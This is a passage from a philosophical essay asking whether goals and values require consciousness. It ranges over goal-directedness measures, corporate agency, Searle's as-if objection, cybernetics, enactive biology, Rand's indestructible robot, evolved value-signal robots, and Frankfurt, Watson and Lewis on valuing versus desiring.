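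A system gets the same score for avoiding something as for seeking it. A mouse that runs away from the cheese with probability 0.8 also scores 0.19, because the goal of getting cheese is just as helpful for predicting where it will go. MacDermott and colleagues point out that we could distinguish a mouse that loves cheese from one that fears it by making the score negative whenever a system does worse than chance. This wouldn't settle every case like Ana's, since someone can do worse than chance by mistake, for example by trusting a bad chess book.

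The score also depends on which results we look at. If the goal can be about the system's own actions, any system that behaves predictably gets the highest possible score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by looking at the effects of the actions. Even then, the measure doesn't always distinguish means from ends. They prove that if a system's decisions affect some result only through an intermediate step, the system scores at least as high for the intermediate step as for the result, provided we allow any utility function over each. If a miser and a philanthropist both spend their lives making money, we have to look at what they do with it to learn which one values money for its own sake.

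Success at an easy goal is weaker evidence than success at a hard one. MacDermott and colleagues tested this in a small simulated world where an agent had to reach a goal region without falling off a cliff. As they enlarged the goal region from one square to four, the best possible behaviour scored lower, because more ways of behaving would have succeeded.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, instead measure how much more likely a behaviour is to result from picking a goal at random and pursuing it almost optimally than from picking a behaviour at random. In small simulated worlds, agents whose behaviour they rated as more goal-directed tended to keep more options open and spend less time standing still. This measure doesn't refer to experience either.

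### The thermostat again

The highest possible score for a single decision is the logarithm of the number of options. A system reaches it by always taking the best option, if there is only one best option each time. A thermostat that always switches correctly between its two options, on and off, scores log 2 for a single decision, or about 0.69, the same as the perfect mouse.

The mouse can get a higher score in a richer environment. If it comes to ten forks in a row, each with four paths, and always takes the single best one, it scores ten times log 4, or about 13.9. But the thermostat can match that by making the right choice twenty times. The score measures how much evidence we have that something is pursuing a goal, and evidence accumulates even if the system keeps doing the same thing.

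Unlike the thermostat, the mouse makes many kinds of decisions. It climbs, digs, gnaws through a bag and waits for the cat to leave, all to get food. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* argues that an animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many sensory inputs, and that no single chemical explanation covers these cases and no others. The cases are alike in that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will get it. One simple mechanism already explains everything the thermostat does, so we don't need a goal to connect its actions.

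This gives the interpretationist a good reason to take the mouse's goals more seriously than the thermostat's. But the range of a system's decisions can grow gradually, so it doesn't give a sharp boundary. An interpretationist will probably put thermostats at the bottom of the scale, whereas Morris leaves them out.

### Corporations

Large corporations set prices, hire and fire people, lobby governments, sue their rivals and move factories abroad. We can often predict what they will do by supposing that they want to make money, without knowing who works there. We expect an airline to respond when a competitor cuts prices, even if the airline has replaced its entire management since the last price war.

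In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), List points out that economists routinely treat firms as rational agents that maximise profit. In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, List and Philip Pettit argue that suitably organised groups really are agents. As List summarises the argument, such groups meet the functional conditions for having beliefs and desires, although they are made of people instead of electronic parts.

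A company's aims can differ from those of its members. Suppose three directors agree to launch a product only if demand is growing and the factory is ready. The first thinks both are true. The second thinks demand is growing but the factory isn't ready. The third thinks the factory is ready but demand isn't growing. Two of the three therefore oppose the launch. Yet if the board votes on each condition separately, both conditions get a majority, so the company goes ahead. We can explain this decision by what the company accepts and what it is trying to do, even though most of its directors would have decided differently.

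If interpretationism is correct, corporations have desires, and probably values, even if they have no experiences. A defender of the consciousness requirement could point out that a company wouldn't pursue anything if its employees didn't care about their salaries. That may be true, but it shows only that the employees' feelings help cause the company's behaviour, not that the company has feelings. Since the requirement applies to whatever has the values, the defender has to say that the company doesn't literally value growth.

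A group such as a company can pursue aims that are not simply those of its members, but it is much less clear that pursuing an aim in this way amounts to caring about it. When a company announces that it values its customers, people tend to doubt that it cares about them, even if it treats them well.

### The as-if objection

The philosopher John Searle objects that ascriptions like these are only *as-if*. When the grass turns brown, we may say that the lawn is thirsty. This is useful because it reminds us to water the lawn, but the lawn doesn't want water. On Searle's view, we speak the same way when we say that a thermostat wants the room to be warmer. The description may be convenient, but that doesn't show that the thermostat has a desire.

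He makes a similar point about understanding in his best-known thought experiment. In McCarthy's version, a person who knows no Chinese memorises rules for manipulating Chinese characters. By following the rules, he produces intelligent replies to Chinese sentences without knowing what the sentences or his replies mean. We could extend the example to values, since the replies might express a love of opera even if the person producing them can't stand it.

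McCarthy answers that Searle has confused the person with the process the person carries out. A computer executes only its own machine language, but a program running on it can execute instructions in a different language. Likewise, the process may understand Chinese even though the person doesn't, and it may love opera even though he hates it. On this answer, we can't infer that the process lacks something because the person lacks it. But the only reason it gives us to think that the process loves anything is that describing it that way works, and Searle thinks that isn't enough.

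An interpretationist can add that the lawn is a poor comparison. Calling it thirsty tells us little more than that it is dry. If we turn off the sprinkler, the lawn won't look for water elsewhere the way a thirsty dog would. But this shows only that some ascriptions are more useful than others. Dennett refuses to separate the systems that really have beliefs and desires from those we merely treat as having them. He thinks any attempt would either go on forever or end in an arbitrary decision. That will sound to Searle like giving up on the question.

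### Indispensable explanations

List's reply concedes more to Searle. On Dennett's view, being well explained as an agent makes something an agent. List claims only that if we can't explain a system well without treating it as an agent, this is evidence that it is one. List compares this to physics, where the success of explanations that mention gravity is evidence that gravity exists.

The evidence that something has values is strongest when we cannot explain its behaviour without them. List says that we shouldn't see something as a choosing agent unless doing so explains its behaviour clearly better than the alternatives. We can explain a thermostat, List's example, as a simple mechanism, so we have no need to ascribe choices to it. List says the same of a chess computer, because we can describe it as a device that moves from one position to the next according to a fixed rule. This is less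 convincing, since the simplest way to state the rule may be that the computer picks the move that scores best by its own standard. List acknowledges in a footnote that such a description may not get rid of the idea of choice.

List argues that describing an AI system as an algorithm doesn't rule out its having aims, because the same system can have several correct descriptions at different levels. A human body is a collection of cells obeying the laws of chemistry, but we still need to mention people's beliefs and aims to explain why they vote as they do. As part of a theory of free will, List also proposes a causal condition that would help to separate real desires from convenient fictions. A mental state controls an action if the agent would not have acted without that state, and would still have acted with it in similar circumstances. We could look for such states in a program, but a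 lawn has no state of wanting water that we could change without changing how dry it is.

This seems to be the best reply to the charge that such ascriptions are always as-if. It allows us to be wrong about whether a system has desires and specifies what kind of evidence would count. But it doesn't show that desires can exist without consciousness. List defines a desire as a representation of a state to be achieved, or a ranking of such states, and deliberately leaves experience out of the definition. He acknowledges that some philosophers think agency, or the capacity to have states that are about things, requires consciousness. They could accept all his explanations and still say that what he has found in a corporation or a program plays the role of a desire without being one. Searle is among them, since he holds that a state is mental only if it is the kind of state that could become conscious.

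## What makes a goal a system's own

We can predict what a thermostat or a hungry mouse will do from the result it pursues, but the mouse's goal seems to belong to the mouse, while the thermostat's seems to belong to whoever set the dial. The mouse will die if it never finds food, whereas the thermostat loses nothing if the room gets cold. If we can explain this difference without mentioning experience, then some things that feel nothing would have goals of their own, whether or not anyone found it useful to ascribe them. Such goals would be less than conscious desires but more than Searle's as-if talk.

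### Purpose as feedback

During the Second World War, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, a short essay that grew out of this work was central to the founding of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. That essay, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), defines purpose by what a thing does, regardless of what it is made of.

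"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) starts with *active* behaviour, in which the thing itself supplies the energy for what it does. Active behaviour is purposeful if we can interpret it as directed at some final condition. The paper admits that this is vague, and makes it more precise with *negative feedback*, in which signals from the goal show how far away it still is, and this error controls what the thing does next. A torpedo that steers by signals from its target has a purpose in this sense. A clock does not, although someone designed it for a purpose, because its movement doesn't lead up to any final condition. A gun doesn't have a purpose in this sense either, because it can just as well be fired at random.

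When we drink from a glass of water, we choose to drink but not how far to contract each muscle. Feedback could explain how the movement still reaches its goal and one way it can go wrong. If a machine that chases a moving light corrects its course too strongly, it overshoots, then overshoots further in the opposite direction, and eventually misses the light. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed the same pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain. When such a patient lifts a glass, the hand swings more and more widely until the water spills.

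This account covers both animals and machines and doesn't refer to experience. *The Teleological Mechanism*, an online forum post about the essay, goes further and proposes that anything with this kind of active behaviour *cares* about something. The post's examples include humans, plants, bacteria, AI and many types of machines. This proposal is close to the action claim, and it would also apply to a heating system.

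### The marble in the bowl

A pendulum comes to rest in the same position after every disturbance, and a marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom whenever we push it away, yet nobody thinks that either has a goal. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, calls the task of excluding such cases the *equilibrium problem*. A mammal's kidneys and muscles seem to keep water at about 90 per cent of its blood in the same way. The kidneys remove more water when there is too much, and the muscles release some when there is too little. We need a reason to say that the mammal's system has a goal and the marble doesn't.

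The obvious reason is that the marble is too simple. The philosopher Ernest Nagel tried to say what kind of complexity it lacks, and Bedau tests several versions of the idea by building stranger pendulums:

- Perhaps several independent factors must affect a goal-directed system. But if we hang the pendulum from a rubber band that changes length with the temperature, it meets this condition and still has no goal.
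- Perhaps several independent forces must bring the system back. But gravity and magnetism both bring back a steel pendulum that swings above a magnet.
- Perhaps the correction must depend on how the system is put together, and not just on laws of nature. A governor, a device with spinning arms that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed, stops working if we unhitch it from the engine. But the marble also stops returning if we smash the bowl.
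- Perhaps the link between disturbance and correction must be complicated. But we can make it as complicated as we like, for instance by letting the traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge control the temperature of the rubber band.

Rosenblueth and colleagues have a reply that these examples don't fully rebut. A marble is passive, since whoever pushes it up the side supplies the energy that brings it down again. A battery-powered electromagnet under the pendulum would let the apparatus supply some of the energy itself, but nothing in it would detect an error and adjust the pull. A torpedo has a sensor that does this. So we may be able to use the cybernetic account to distinguish a torpedo from a pendulum, but not a mouse from a thermostat, because both detect errors and correct them.

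Bedau rejects the view that a system has a goal only if people take an interest in the state to which it returns, because there are surely living things that pursue goals though nobody has discovered them. The marble also wouldn't acquire a goal if someone cared a great deal about where it ended up.

### Good for whom?

Bedau's own explanation is that the marble's behaviour doesn't benefit anything. A woodpecker benefits from looking for grubs, and the people who use a steam engine benefit from its steady speed, but a marble can roll to the bottom of a bowl without anything benefiting.

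To test this, Bedau keeps the marble and the bowl as they are and adds a benefit. In one example, an animal gets its sense of balance from an organ made of a marble-like object in a bowl-like one. In another, people put a marble in a bowl on a surface to find out how stable the surface is. In both cases the marble moves exactly as before, but now it has a function and belongs to a larger system with a goal. Bedau argues that the benefit makes the difference, not just being part of a larger system, because a marble-like part of a solar system would not acquire a goal by being there, even though a solar system is also large and complicated.

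The test shows that a benefit can give a mechanism a function. It's less clear that every goal requires a benefit. Suppose some junk in a scrapyard happened to fall together into a machine that chases lights and steers around obstacles. The machine would benefit nobody, but it would be as goal-directed as a torpedo. Bedau claims only that value is at least part of what the marble lacks, and this claim is more convincing about functions than about all goal-directed behaviour.

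Bedau thinks that we cannot say what a system's goal is until we know what would be good for someone or something. If he is right, defenders of the action claim reason in the wrong order when they start with what a system pursues and conclude that the system values it. A faulty thermostat that reliably holds a room at 35 degrees shows why his view is attractive. If behaviour alone determined the goal, the thermostat's goal would be 35 degrees and it would be working perfectly.

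But a thermostat's proper temperature is good for the people in the room, just as the governor's steady speed is good for the people who use the engine. For a goal to be the system's own, the benefit has to go to the system itself. Bedau thinks that only things whose interests don't depend on anyone else's can benefit in this way, and that plants are among them. Water is good for a plant even if nobody wants the plant. A whirlpool in a draining bath also needs a steady supply of water, but the water isn't good for the whirlpool. Bedau leaves it to a theory of value to explain this difference.

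He also points out that water can be in a plant's interests without the plant *taking* an interest in it, since plants presumably have no attitudes. So even if we can explain why some things are good for a plant, we still have to ask whether it values them.

### Living things can fail

Several biologists and philosophers explain the difference between the plant and the whirlpool by how living things stay in existence. Thompson (2022), in *Could All Life Be Sentient?*, sets out the version that belongs to the *enactive* approach, on which explaining minds takes the same basic concepts as explaining life. For a single cell, it goes roughly as follows:

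1. A cell is a network of chemical reactions inside a membrane. The reactions produce the membrane, and the membrane provides conditions that the reactions need to continue. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called this kind of self-production *autopoiesis*.
2. The process is *precarious*. Its parts cannot keep going without the rest of the network, so if the network stops, they run down.
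3. Some conditions therefore bring the cell closer to falling apart, and others take it further away.
4. The cell can register this difference and act on it, by moving or by changing its surroundings.
5. So things are good or bad for the cell, by a standard that comes from its own way of staying in existence and not from an observer or a designer.

Step 4 is necessary because self-production alone doesn't require a cell to do anything. Thompson mentions artificial chemical systems whose membranes regenerate themselves but which have no metabolism and don't direct their behaviour towards anything around them. They eventually break down without ever acting to improve their situation.

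The whirlpool also fails at step 4. Heylighen compares living things with rivers, flames and hurricanes, which likewise exist only while energy or matter flows through them. Outside forces maintain those flows. A river does nothing to replenish itself in a drought, but a plant grows deeper roots.

Heylighen also gives an account of how living things came to know what is good for them, or at least to act as if they knew. Natural selection eliminates animals that eat poison, but the animals that die cannot learn from the mistake. The psychologist Donald Campbell proposed that evolution has equipped organisms with *vicarious selectors*, internal mechanisms that reject a bad option before it does damage. Taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a bitter berry that could have killed it. Later selectors build on earlier ones. Pain makes an animal pull back from a thorn, and an animal with foresight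 can avoid the whole bush because it expects the pain.

This gives us a standard for error, which we lacked when we had only behaviour to go on. Heylighen's example is a sweet fruit that happens to be poisonous. The animal's eager pursuit of the fruit fits a taste for it, but we can say that this taste has misled the animal, because sweetness normally indicates food. An interpretationist would have to reach the same result from patterns in the animal's behaviour.

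Self-maintenance and natural selection don't always favour the same thing. A honeybee that stings a mammal to defend its hive usually dies. The enactive standard concerns the individual's own survival, so by that standard stinging is about as bad for the bee as anything could be. It may still be a success by the evolutionary standard, because it helps protect relatives that carry many of the same genes. Heylighen counts survival, growth and reproduction together as fitness, so his account leaves open which of them is the bee's own good when they conflict.

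### A bacterium in search of sugar

Thompson describes how a bacterium behaves in water that contains more sugar on one side than on the other. It alternates between swimming in a straight line and tumbling at random. While the sugar level rises, it keeps its direction. If the level falls, it tumbles until it happens on a direction in which the level rises again.

Suppose the bacterium sets off across the sugar gradient and the sugar gets slightly scarcer. It tumbles and by chance ends up pointing straight down the gradient. The sugar now gets scarcer faster, so the bacterium tumbles again. This time it points up the gradient, the sugar increases, and it swims on. The bacterium can find more sugar without knowing where it is, because it only has to compare the current concentration with the one a moment earlier and change direction when the concentration falls.

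The marble also ends up in one place from many starting points, but the bacterium differs from it in three ways. It powers its own swimming, it uses a comparison to control what it does, and it needs the sugar it finds. The sugar feeds the chemical reactions that build the bacterium and drive its swimming, so a bacterium that goes without food for long enough dies.

Suppose a researcher adds a chemical that triggers the bacterium's sugar sensor but has no food value. The bacterium swims towards it just as it swam towards the sugar. If we looked only at what it pursues, we would have to say it wants whatever triggers the sensor. On the biological account, it is making a mistake, because the sensor is there to help it find food. This seems a clear advantage over the cybernetic account.

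If the biological account is right, sugar is good for the bacterium and the bacterium behaves accordingly. The bacterium has a goal, and it has preferences in Heylighen's sense, since it consistently favours more sugar over less. But it cannot regard sugar as worth caring about, and nothing in the account requires it to find sugar pleasant. People who say the bacterium values sugar are therefore using the word for something much simpler than a human commitment, such as a witness's commitment to honesty.

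### Might all living things feel?

If bacteria do feel something, this dispute would look quite different. Everything with biological values would also have experiences, and one could accept both the biological account and the consciousness requirement. Thompson examines the view that all organisms are sentient, which the nineteenth-century biologist Ernst Haeckel called *biopsychism*. In simplified form, the enactive argument for it is:

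1. Anything that must keep itself going in precarious conditions, and can regulate itself to do so, responds to things as good or bad.
2. All living things are like this.
3. Responding to things as good or bad involves feeling attracted or repelled by them.
4. So all living things feel something.

Thompson accepts the first two premises, which are working principles of the enactive approach, but thinks the third is the problem. Bacteria are certainly attracted to sugar in the sense that they swim towards it. The argument moves from this to the claim that they *feel* drawn to it, without giving the reason that this step needs.

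The psychologist Arthur Reber and the cell biologist František Baluška defend biopsychism, the view that all living things are sentient. They argue that without sentience, early cells would have behaved too rigidly to survive in a changing environment. Thompson asks why cells couldn't be flexible without feeling anything. Reber and Baluška also note that anaesthetics that make people unconscious stop some single-celled organisms from responding to stimuli. But anaesthetics affect cells in many ways, so the loss of response doesn't show that the organisms were sentient.

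Thompson finds the case for limiting sentience to animals inconclusive too. The biologists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka propose an open-ended kind of learning as a marker of consciousness. An animal capable of it can link new combinations of stimuli with good or bad results and later revise those links. They think most vertebrates and some invertebrates can do this. Even if the marker is reliable, its absence wouldn't show that an organism feels nothing. And to check whether it is reliable, we would already have to know which creatures are conscious. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith rejects biopsychism partly because, in what bacteria do, "feeling just seems to not be part of the picture". Thompson has watched films of bacteria and has no difficulty seeing feeling there, and it is hard to see how either could persuade the other.

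Even if biopsychism is true, and no organism has values without experience, it doesn't follow that an organism's values depend on its experience. The bacterium needs sugar to keep itself going, and that would explain why sugar is good for it even if it felt nothing. Thompson also observes that insect colonies and immune systems may have the kind of organisation that the first premise describes, although we don't think of them as sentient individuals. If that organisation is enough for values, an ant colony could have values of its own, even if each ant feels something and the colony as a whole does not.

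### Rand's indestructible robot

The novelist Ayn Rand also restricts values to living things. *The Objectivist Ethics* (Rand 1964) defines a value as "that which one acts to gain and/or keep". This definition alone is nearly the action claim. But Rand adds that a value must be of value *to* someone and *for* something, and that it requires a being that can act to achieve a goal "in the face of an alternative". In her view the basic alternative is to exist or not to exist, and only living things face it, since a plant's life can end even though its matter remains.

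To support this, Rand imagines an immortal, indestructible robot that moves and acts but that nothing can affect. She concludes that it could have no values because it would have nothing to gain or lose. Moen (2012) explains the thought sympathetically in *Is Life the Ultimate Value?*. We first learn what a value is by watching creatures pursue things, as a cat pursues a mouse, and most of what they pursue helps keep them alive. On Rand's view, the concept of a value depends on there being a life that something could threaten or improve, just as the concept of a funeral depends on there being deaths.

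Rand's verdict is plausible, but her robot lacks so many things that we cannot tell which one matters. In *Critique of "The Objectivist Ethics"*, the philosopher Michael Huemer argues that if the robot isn't conscious, perhaps that is why it has no values. If it is conscious but has no desires, feelings or moral beliefs, perhaps that is why. And if nothing can affect it, it cannot even perceive its surroundings.

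A fair test would remove only the ability to die. Huemer describes a robot that cannot die but loves several people, has a passion for classical music, wants philosophical knowledge and holds strong moral convictions. It seems obvious that this robot has values. It could still lose its friends or fail to learn what it wants to know. So Rand's example supports, at most, the claim that a being nothing can affect has no values. It doesn't support restricting values to things that can die, or to living things.

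Huemer's robot has feelings, so it would satisfy someone who thinks values require consciousness. If we remove the feelings but leave everything else, including how it seeks out and protects its friends, it becomes the functional zombie, about which people's intuitions differ. The example cannot settle whether having something at stake requires experience, because we can describe the stakes either as what the robot works to protect or as what it would be upset to lose.

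Some values that ordinary people hold are also hard to reconcile with Rand's argument. Someone on a hunger strike values a cause more than staying alive, and a parent may care what happens to a child long after the parent dies. Heylighen can explain how such values arose, since people have learned concepts, beliefs and social norms on top of their bodily selectors. But explaining where a value came from doesn't make it a concern for survival. Moen, who defends part of Rand's view, accepts life as the proper standard for practical reasoning but thinks the ultimate purpose of valuing is happiness, which we would normally take to involve experience.

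Huemer has another objection, which also applies to step 5 of the biological account. If an organism will cease to exist unless it acts in certain ways, it doesn't follow that its existence is good, even for the organism. A storm cloud will disappear unless it absorbs more water vapour, but we don't conclude that vapour is good for the cloud. Enactive theorists can reply that a cloud doesn't detect that it is running short of vapour and go looking for more. The general point is harder for them to answer, because even if a thing maintains and regulates itself to stay in existence, someone could still ask why staying in existence is good for it. The best answer may be that we already talk about what is good for plants, whose health or sickness seems to be a matter of fact, and that there is no further fact to find about what is good for a plant.

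### Robots that can break

Unlike Rand's indestructible robot, real robots are easy to destroy. The website Check Your Premises quotes an objection from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which cites Robert Nozick, that a robot can be harmed by its own malfunction. If having something to lose is enough to have values, such a robot has them.

A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger when its battery runs low seems to be a good candidate for having a goal of its own. It acts, it corrects its errors, and it will stop working if it doesn't reach the charger. An enactive theorist can reply that it doesn't produce itself. If its battery runs out, its parts are all still there, and it will work again when we charge it a month later. Heylighen says that an organism dies when its self-production stops. This is a real difference, though we could narrow it by enabling the robot to repair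 its motors and replace its worn parts.

Heylighen's appeal to natural selection raises a similar problem. A history of selection is supposed to give an animal's sense of taste its standard of success, but artefacts have such histories too. Heylighen himself says that people keep useful technologies and abandon the rest, and that machine learning speeds up this process by strengthening whatever responses succeed. He calls reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, a form of vicarious selection. He denies that this selection gives artefacts, including language models, inherent values, because it selects them for serving their users and not for maintaining themselves.

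Whom selection benefits doesn't fully explain why a cow has goals of its own and a milking machine doesn't. People have bred dairy cows for centuries to give more milk, which serves people, but a cow still has a good of its own, which can conflict with ours. The difference is probably that the cow still has to keep itself alive, whatever we bred it for. If so, self-maintenance matters more than selection, and the account gives no reason to exclude machines as such. A machine that continually rebuilt itself, and regulated what it did in order to keep doing so, would have goals of its own for the same reason that a bacterium does.

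### A signal for "good"

Perhaps we could give an artefact values more directly, by building in a part that signals how well the artefact is doing. Some neuroscientists and roboticists call such a part of a brain or robot a *value system*. For example, when a hand gets close to the thing it is reaching for, the value system sends a signal that strengthens the connections that produced the movement.

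Rohde and Di Paolo, in *“Value Signals” and Adaptation*, tested the idea with simulated robots. Each robot had two wheels and two light sensors, one on each side, which registered only whether they detected light. A program started with 30 robots, selected those that did best, and varied their control networks over many generations. A robot did well if it approached a series of lights and one of its artificial neurons gave a signal that matched its progress.

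In the robot that Rohde and Di Paolo analysed in detail, this signal was very accurate. It rose as the robot approached the light and was highest when it arrived. But the neuron that produced the signal received input only from the two light sensors, and it followed an odd rule. Its output was about 0 if neither sensor or only the right one detected light, about 0.5 if both did, and about 0.8 if only the left one did. They summarised the rule by saying that seeing with the left eye was good, and seeing with the right eye or not at all was bad.

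The rule worked because of the way the robot moved. It turned right until its left sensor detected the light, approached with both sensors mostly lit, and then circled the light anticlockwise so that only the left sensor could detect it. In a robot that moved differently, the same signal might have meant nothing.

Rohde and Di Paolo then selected robots for a high signal instead of for reaching the light. They kept the neuron as it was and let only the strengths of three connections between sensors and wheels evolve. The robots quickly got worse at finding lights, and after 50 generations one was avoiding them. The changes that raised the signal had also destroyed the way of moving that made it a sign of success. In other robots, where the neuron could influence the wheels, it sometimes just passed on an inverted signal from the right sensor.

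The network was very small, and a more elaborate signal might have survived the changes. Rohde and Di Paolo grant that engineers can keep a signal's meaning stable by constraining a robot's situation tightly enough. Still, their experiment shows that part of a system can track success accurately without evaluating anything. An observer who found such a neuron in an animal's brain could easily conclude that the animal was judging its own progress.

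It is easy to read too much into the signal even when we know how it works. At one point the experimenters moved the light far away, and it happened to land in view of the robot's left sensor. The signal stayed high only because the neuron was responding to light on the left. Rohde and Di Paolo describe this as the robot's "justified optimism" that it would soon arrive, and the robot had in fact started its approach at once.

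The same caution applies to vicarious selectors. A bitter taste helps an animal only because of what its body can digest and which plants grow around it, so we cannot identify the animal's values with the taste mechanism alone. But the taste mechanism belongs to a body that poison can kill, whereas nothing in the experiment was good or bad for the robots. They needed light only because the experimenters selected them for finding it.

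## The difference between valuing something and wanting it

People often object to what they themselves pursue, which a bacterium seeking sugar cannot do. A heroin addict may want the drug badly and go to great trouble to get it, while wishing to be rid of the craving. The craving is as much the addict's own as hunger is, yet it seems wrong to say that the addict values heroin. If the addict does not value it, then valuing something takes more than wanting it and acting on that want. It remains to be settled whether this further requirement involves experience.

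### Three addicts

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Frankfurt (1971) imagines three addicts who have the same physiological condition and always give in to their cravings. The *unwilling addict* hates the addiction and tries everything to overcome it. The *wanton addict* may also have conflicting urges, but doesn't care which wins. The *willing addict* is delighted to be addicted, and would try to bring the craving back if it began to fade.

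Frankfurt's three addicts all want the drug and take it, but they differ in their *second-order desires*, which are desires about their own desires. The unwilling addict wants to be moved by the desire to abstain, and the willing addict wants to be moved by the craving. The wanton addict has no preference between the two. A wanton can reason well about how to get what it wants, but it never considers whether to want it. Frankfurt thinks very young children and all non-human animals with desires are wantons too.

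Frankfurt was writing about free will, while Watson's *Free Agency* (1975) directly distinguishes wanting from valuing. In Watson's examples, a mother has a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. Both want to do something they give no value at all, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh.

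For Watson, our values are the principles and ends that we would, when calm and not deceiving ourselves, put forward as defining a good and defensible life. Together with our factual beliefs, they lead us to judgments about what it would be best to do. But we may act from an appetite, a passion or a habit instead. Values can't be completely separate from motivation, because we would doubt that someone held a value if they were never inclined to act on it.

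A person can also feel strongly about something without valuing it. Watson describes someone whose upbringing left them averse to divorce, although they see no reason to stay married. They may feel guilty about leaving, but in Watson's sense they don't value staying.

A defender of the action claim can accept much of this. The unwilling addict pours the drug away and asks friends for help, and the willing addict does neither, so their behaviour as a whole shows different priorities. Watson warns that it won't be easy to draw the distinction in behavioural terms, since valuing something, like wanting it, partly consists in being disposed to try to get it. The addicts show that we can't identify what people value with the desire they act on, but not that the distinction is impossible to draw in behavioural terms.

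Real addicts may not fit Frankfurt's descriptions. Savulescu and Foddy, in their liberal account of addiction, hold that we don't know whether an addict values anything more than satisfying the addictive desire. Holton and Berridge (2014), in *Addiction between compulsion and choice*, accept that the desire for a drug comes to operate independently, but add that people who can't control the brain system behind it may still have some control over how that system affects their actions. So the helpless unwilling addict may be rare. The distinction between valuing and wanting holds even if no such addicts exist, because the squash player also wants something he doesn't value.

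### Wanting to want

The philosopher David Lewis proposed that to value something is to desire to desire it. He needed an account of valuing because he defined values in *Dispositional theories of value* (1989) as, roughly, what we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. On his account, an unwilling addict doesn't value heroin, as we would expect, because he desires it but doesn't desire to desire it.

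One of Frankfurt's examples poses a problem for Lewis's view that valuing something is desiring to desire it. A doctor who treats drug addicts wants to crave the drug in order to understand the patients better. The doctor desires to desire the drug, but doesn't value it and may have no wish to take it. Lewis's defenders could reply that the doctor wants the craving only as a means, and that valuing requires wanting the desire for its own sake.

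Watson has a more basic objection to giving higher-order desires a special status. If I have two conflicting desires and add a desire to act on one rather than the other, I now have three desires, and nothing yet explains why the third should represent my own view. I might not care about it either. Frankfurt answers that a person can commit decisively to one desire, after which no further question arises about what they want to want. Watson replies that the commitment, rather than the higher-order desire, then makes the chosen desire the person's own, and that we can commit ourselves to a course of action without thinking about our desires at all. Someone choosing a career usually asks which work is most worth doing, and rarely which of their desires they would like to act on.

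Our reaction to the addict may also depend less on higher-order desires than it seems. Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, describes Sandra, who craves heroin and wishes she didn't. Many people think the craving is not part of her true self. But when someone rejects a desire to do something good, people tend to think that desire is part of the person's true self. Knobe suggests we generally treat what is good about a thing as its essence. What people regard as someone's true self is not quite the same as what that person values, but some of our confidence that the addict doesn't value heroin may still come from our own low opinion of heroin.

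Lewis's account of valuing doesn't mention experience. On this account, a thermostat or a bacterium doesn't value warmth because it has no attitude towards its own states. Frankfurt explicitly allows that people can want things without being aware of it, and without feeling anything at the prospect of getting them. The view that values require consciousness is compatible with this, but Lewis's account also allows a being that is never conscious to have values, unless desire itself depends on feeling.

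The account of valuing as desiring to desire excludes thermostats only if we are strict about what counts as a desire. If we follow McCarthy and ascribe a goal to a thermostat, then adding a controller that lowers its setting at night produces a device that seems to have a goal about its goal. If that were enough for desiring to desire, the device would have values.

### Believing that something is good

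Perhaps the unwilling addict doesn't value heroin because the addict doesn't believe it is good. Watson's early account comes close to this, and the philosopher Michael Smith later wrote that to value something is to believe it is valuable. The theory needs an explanation of "valuable" that doesn't rely on valuing. If "valuable" just means "worth valuing", then to value something is to believe it is worth valuing, and Lewis objected that this is circular.

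People can also easily believe that something is valuable without valuing it. Kubala (2017), in *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, cites Sigrún Svavarsdóttir's example of the Icelandic sagas. Many people accept that the sagas are great literature but have no wish to read them and wouldn't be upset to miss a lecture about them. This isn't irrational, because there are more good things than anyone has the time or emotional energy to care about. Watson came to think he had been wrong to equate valuing with judging good, because such judgments have no fixed connection with motivation.

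In the 1989 symposium to which Lewis also contributed, Smith argues that there must be some connection between valuing something and wanting it. We deliberate to decide what to do. If we could conclude that an option was desirable and still wonder whether to care, deliberation would never get us to act. Adding a separate desire to do whatever is desirable wouldn't help, because we would need to explain how deliberation produces that desire. But Smith accepts that the connection can fail, since someone who is exhausted or in despair may see as clearly as ever what would be good and have no desire to pursue it. He concludes that a person who judges an action desirable either has some motive to do it or is irrational.

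Smith also distinguishes between recognising a norm and embracing it. Someone may know that etiquette requires a third-person reply to a third-person letter, yet have no desire to follow the rule. They could know what a moral code requires in the same way. So being able to say correctly which things count as good doesn't show that someone values them.

Kubala argues that we can also value something without believing it valuable. His example is Rafael, who thinks professional sport is a waste of time. While living in Munich during the 2008 European football championship, Rafael starts watching matches in pubs, reads about the German players, and is frustrated when Spain scores in the final. He isn't ashamed of these feelings. When someone points out how much he now cares about football and asks whether it is a worthwhile pursuit, he still says no.

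One could reply that Rafael values the excitement of the tournament, which he does think is good because it brings people together. Kubala suggests watching what he does after the tournament. If he keeps following football and minds who wins, he probably values football itself. One could also insist that he must have an unacknowledged belief that football is valuable. But our only evidence for this belief would be his emotions and behaviour, so we seem to be relying on those when we say that he values it.

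Kubala thinks trashy television can be like this too. Some people want to watch a particular bad show and would be sad if the channel cancelled it. If they valued the show only as a way to relax, they would happily switch to a more relaxing one.

Rafael clearly cares about football, but it is less clear that he values it in Watson's sense, since he wouldn't defend it as part of a good life. In ordinary speech, "value" seems to cover both caring about something and judging it to be part of a good life. We can say that Rafael has come to value his evenings at the pub, or that he spends them on something he doesn't value, and there is some truth in each.

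If valuing something means believing it is valuable, then whether valuing requires consciousness depends on whether belief does. On this view a thermostat values nothing, because even if we grant that it believes the room is too cold, it has no concept of good. A corporation might value things. Its board could adopt the view that honest accounts are worth having even when they cost money, and could revise company policy to fit. If List is right about group agents, the company would then have a belief about what is valuable, and no director would have to share it.

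### Caring without a plan

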